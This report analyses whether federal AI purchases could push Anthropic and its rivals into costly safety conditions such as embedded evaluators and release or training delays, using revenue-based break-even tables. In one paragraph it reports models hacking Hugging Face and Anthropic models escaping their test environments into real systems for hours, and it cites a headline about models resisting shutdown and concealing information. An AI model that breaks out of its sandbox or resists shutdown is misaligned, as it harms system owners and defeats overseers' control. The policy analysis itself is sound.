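The rule uses profit because federal sales may be less profitable than other sales. Suppose it costs Anthropic 40 cents to serve tokens with a list price of $1. Anthropic would make 60 cents from a customer paying full price and 20 cents from an agency with the 40% federal discount. On that assumption, $0.67 billion of government sales would bring in about $0.22 billion of profit.

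The burden of complying depends partly on what the developer wants. It can be close to zero for a measure the company already planned, and very high for one it objects to on principle, as Anthropic did with the any-lawful-use term.

### Ranking conditions by cost

| Condition | Main cost to the developer | Recent case | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time | Anthropic's framework for a California law | Millions of dollars |
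| Give evaluators access before release | Staff time and the risk of exposing trade secrets | An outside group's 11 weeks inside Anthropic | Small in cash, hard to price in secrets |
| Delay a release | Sales of the new model and customers lost to rivals | Mythos, held back from February to June 2026 | Up to about $2 billion a month for Anthropic |
| Limit or postpone a training run | Every model built on the run is late or weaker | Anthropic's next model, postponed at least six weeks | Probably higher than for a release delay of the same length |

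A safety framework is a document that explains how a developer tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Even ten people working on one full-time at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. But a developer can meet a requirement to have a framework without changing much. Anthropic wrote one to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* takes this as a sign that developers will submit one document for the law and use another in practice. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the California framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

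Outside evaluators are harder for developers to accept because they may learn things that rivals would value. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then did the same. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. thezvi writes that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and inconvenient. Developers would accept a federal condition more easily if the evaluators reported confidentially to an agency, though the public would then learn less.

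Delaying a release reduces sales. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, although some partners got access in April. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's revenue still grew 144% in the second quarter, when Mythos was unavailable to most customers. An earlier release might have brought in much more revenue, but the delay didn't stop growth.

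Postponing a training run affects every model the developer later builds on it. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copied them would have the model.

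Such a delay would cost a developer sales months later, if the finished model arrived after a rival's. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. While computing power is scarce, Anthropic can use machines reserved for training to serve paying customers, so postponing a run might even raise revenue for a few weeks. A permanent limit on the size of training runs would cost more than a postponement, because the developer couldn't catch up by working faster afterward.

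Anthropic also adopted a much less burdensome restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei might lengthen the wait over time.

A 14-day wait for a new model delays research far less than a 14-day halt, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, two weeks without it would set them back a little over two days, and the 90-day wait at the top of the range Amodei wants Congress to require would set them back about 15 days.

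### Why developers pause without pressure from a buyer

Developers have made several of these pauses to deal with their own safety failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* notes that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Four of Anthropic's models also got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and new laws, whether or not it sells to the government.

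The postponed pre-training run is better evidence of what a developer will accept voluntarily, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. The delay also protects Anthropic's business, since a competitor with stolen weights could offer a copy of its best model. Amodei gives another commercial reason for responsible practices in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that the companies they turned down became more interested in adopting it once the recruits told them why.

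Anthropic also spends heavily on safety work. It once said that 6% of its computing power went to safety, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. If that share still held in the first half of 2026, the work cost roughly $0.5 billion in those six months, while the company's forecast implies about $0.3 billion in sales to all US governments over half a year. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees, about 2% of its staff, from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

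Tech Trenches doubts that the pause cost Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November while calling for a slower pace. Its October prospectus also disclosed a delay of more than a month, describing it as a risk to investors because pauses could delay revenue and let rivals get ahead. Tech Trenches still believes that the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

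Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced it, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

A company can also end voluntary restraint whenever it chooses. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own, and the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop. A federal buyer could therefore get something useful for little money by asking Anthropic to let an evaluator confirm the delays it has already chosen, but getting a longer delay would be much harder.

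### What a month's delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of that came from new models, and some came from customers using the models they already had more. The company hasn't published the split, so the table uses several possible splits.

If new models brought in all $5.4 billion over three months, a one-month delay would have cost a third of that, or $1.8 billion. If they brought in half, it would have cost $0.9 billion. The table also shows the cost of a standing rule that delays every new model by a month, assuming each quarter's new models add as much revenue as the third quarter's. The percentages are each cost as a share of annualized revenue, which is about $68 billion.

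| Share of the increase that depended on new models | Cost of one month's delay, once | Cost of a standing one-month delay, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.18 billion (0.3%) | $0.72 billion (1.1%) |
| 25% | $0.45 billion (0.7%) | $1.8 billion (2.6%) |
| 50% | $0.9 billion (1.3%) | $3.6 billion (5.3%) |
| 100% | $1.8 billion (2.6%) | $7.2 billion (10.6%) |

A month's delay can cost more than a year of federal revenue even if new models account for a fairly small share of the revenue increase. If that share is just 6%, the delay costs more than the $100 million a year that the Defense Department's full award would have paid. If federal agencies did half the buying in Anthropic's forecast, or about $0.33 billion a year, the break-even share would be about 18%. If they did all of it, the share would be 37%.

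A contract condition would cover every model released during the contract, so a standing delay is the better comparison. A standing delay costs more than the entire $0.67 billion forecast if new models account for more than about 9% of each quarter's increase.

The realistic share is uncertain. thezvi blames part of the slower third-quarter growth on models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, which suggests that sales depend heavily on having a good new model. Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the quarter ended, and thezvi expects it to lift fourth-quarter results. If it adds four percentage points to growth that quarter, it would bring in about $0.68 billion in three months, as much as all US governments would pay in a year.

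But existing customers have also been spending far more than they did a year ago, and some would have increased their spending without a new model. Anthropic was short of computing power, so a better model might not have let it serve many more customers. Both points suggest a lower share, but the share would have to be below 9% for the full forecast to cover a standing delay.

The table shows lost revenue, but a delay also saves the cost of serving the lost sales. Comparing profits instead makes the government's leverage look even smaller, because the government buys at a discount. If tokens with a list price of $1 cost 40 cents to serve and other customers pay full price, the break-even share for a single delay drops from 37% to about 21%. Large businesses negotiate discounts too, so the real figure is probably in between.

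The same method gives a rough cost for Anthropic's pre-training delay. Six weeks is about half a quarter, so if 25% of the revenue increase depended on new models, the delay would cost about $0.68 billion. Anthropic would then have voluntarily given up revenue equal to a year of its forecast government sales. This estimate is less reliable than the one for a release delay, because the model isn't finished and the company may make up some of the time.

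### How much the government would have to buy

| Federal purchases from Anthropic per year | Share of annualized revenue | Per federal employee with access to OneGov AI, per month | What losing them would cost as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | 1% | $17 | One month's delay, once, if 39% of the increase depended on new models |
| $3.4 billion | 5% | $81 | A standing one-month delay, if 47% did |
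| $6.8 billion | 10% | $162 | A standing one-month delay, if 94% did |

The $0.7 billion row is close to Anthropic's forecast for federal, state and local sales together, so federal purchases could reach it if agencies used Claude heavily. The $3.4 billion row would require five times the forecast. That is $81 a month, for one company's models, for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees whom GSA's AI agreements reach. Engineers running AI agents could use that much, but the average across all those employees would have to be that high. At a 40% discount, $3.4 billion would buy about $5.7 billion of Claude usage at list price.

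These sums assume that the government would certainly carry out its threat and that the developer would lose nothing else. If Anthropic saw only a 50% chance of losing the business, all three sums would have to double.

Indirect losses could reduce the federal spending needed to change a decision. In March 2026 Anthropic's finance chief warned of losing billions of dollars if customers stayed away because of the ban. If such losses came to $2 billion and there were a 50% chance that the government would act, refusing would have an expected cost of $1 billion before counting any federal sales, enough to cover one month's delay at a 50% share. But that threat came from the government's legal powers, not its purchases, and few businesses would leave a supplier because GSA had picked another bidder.

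None of Anthropic's private customers brought in more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If the federal government spent $3.4 billion, it would be about as important to Anthropic as one of its five largest private customers. There is no public evidence that any of these customers has used its spending to get a model delayed, though they may never have tried.

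The threshold is higher for Google and lower for xAI. For Alphabet, 1% of 2025 revenue would be $4 billion and 5% would be $20 billion. For SpaceX's AI segment, 5% would be $160 million, less than the $200 million ceiling of xAI's award. The Defense Department could therefore become a large customer by this standard if it spent the whole ceiling in a year. xAI would still weigh the money against its cost of delay, which might be lower than Anthropic's because xAI has fewer sales to lose.

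### What a government-only version can satisfy

Whether a developer can limit a condition to the government's copy depends on the stage of a model's life that the condition covers.

| Stage | Example of a condition | Can a government-only version meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A smaller or later training run | Only if the developer repeats the run |
| Later training | Fewer refusals, or politically neutral answers | Yes, by training a copy further |
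| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring, or use only in the cloud | Yes |
| Release | A month of extra testing | Yes, unless the condition also covers the public version |
| Company security | Protecting the weights from theft | No, because the versions share most of what a thief would want |

The compliance cost in the decision rule is therefore the cost of changing every version of the model or the cost of keeping a separate one for agencies, whichever is lower. Suppose an agency asks for a month of extra testing. If testing and hosting a separate copy costs $20 million and delaying the public model costs $900 million, the developer will do the extra testing only on the agency's copy and release the public model on time without it.

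The agency could close this gap by requiring the developer to delay every model it sells. This would achieve what safety advocates want, but it would cost the developer $0.9 billion, so the developer would probably turn down the contract.

Pre-training is hard to separate into government and commercial work because it is expensive and one run usually supplies the base for several products. A developer could train a smaller model just for the government, but agencies would be paying for a worse model than private companies use.

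Separate versions also don't address risks that arise before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers need to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. A special version for agencies would not slow that growth, since the developer would still have the more capable model internally. His proposed law would therefore require risk assessments for internal use and training as well as for commercial release.

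Security is an exception because a developer can't protect the government's copy of the weights while leaving nearly identical ones exposed elsewhere in the company. A strict requirement would therefore protect every version. It would also add less to developers' expenses than its full price, because they already want to keep their weights from rivals. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, La Nación reports. A federal buyer that required an independent check of such work might improve security across the company with a modest contract.

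### What changes if every developer faces the same condition

Part of the cost of a delay comes from competition. Customers who can't get a new Claude model may buy a new ChatGPT model instead, and some won't come back. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If every developer waited, customers would have no better model to switch to.

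Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $0.9 billion, of which $0.6 billion is sales lost to rivals and $0.3 billion is new work that customers put off until a better model arrives. If all the developers delay together, each loses only the $0.3 billion. That is less than the $0.67 billion of government sales in Anthropic's forecast, so complying looks worthwhile.

However, the condition is attached to a purchase, so each developer can still refuse and give up the federal business. If one developer refuses while the others delay, it keeps its own $0.3 billion and might take $0.6 billion of sales from its rivals. That $0.9 billion gain would exceed the $0.67 billion it loses by refusing. Once one company leaves, the others face the full cost of competition again.

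Unlike a purchasing condition, a law would still bind a developer that gave up federal sales. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Such a rule might leave a company that wants the industry to slow down almost no worse off overall.

Federal purchasing has the least influence on the developers that might need the most persuading. Meta, for example, has almost no federal sales to lose, so a condition on federal contracts would leave it free to release models on its own schedule.

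The same federal conditions are harder on smaller developers. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic, after its listing, can easily afford testing, an embedded evaluator and a 60- to 90-day wait, while a smaller company trying to catch up would face the same costs with much less money. Such conditions could therefore reduce the number of suppliers, and with it the government's ability to replace one that refuses them.

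### Whether federal use could grow fast enough

Federal spending on Claude could rise quickly from its low starting point, but the federal share of Anthropic's revenue would rise only if that spending grew faster than the rest of the business. Anthropic says use by federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Its total revenue in the twelve months to September was about 13 times the previous year's, according to Financial Express.

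If federal revenue kept growing about one and a half times as fast as the total, as those figures imply, the federal share would take almost four years to go from 1% to 5% and more than five to reach 10%. Both estimates are probably too short, because they start from 1%, which is generous, and rely on growth from a time when Claude was nearly free to agencies.

The federal spending needed to reach a given share of revenue rises as a developer grows. If Anthropic's revenue doubled to about $136 billion a year, federal purchases would have to reach $6.8 billion to make up 5% of it.

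A slowdown in private sales could close the gap between the cost of a delay and government revenue sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and its other products is nearing saturation. If revenue rose by $1.35 billion a quarter instead of $5.4 billion, and half of that increase depended on new models, a standing one-month delay would cost about $0.9 billion a year instead of $3.6 billion. That is not far above Anthropic's forecast of government sales.

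But a slowdown could make Anthropic less willing to accept delays. The Tech Portal reports that the company has to pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within twelve months, nearly all for computing power. If Anthropic were struggling to cover those bills, it would value a federal contract more, but it would also be more anxious to start selling its next model.
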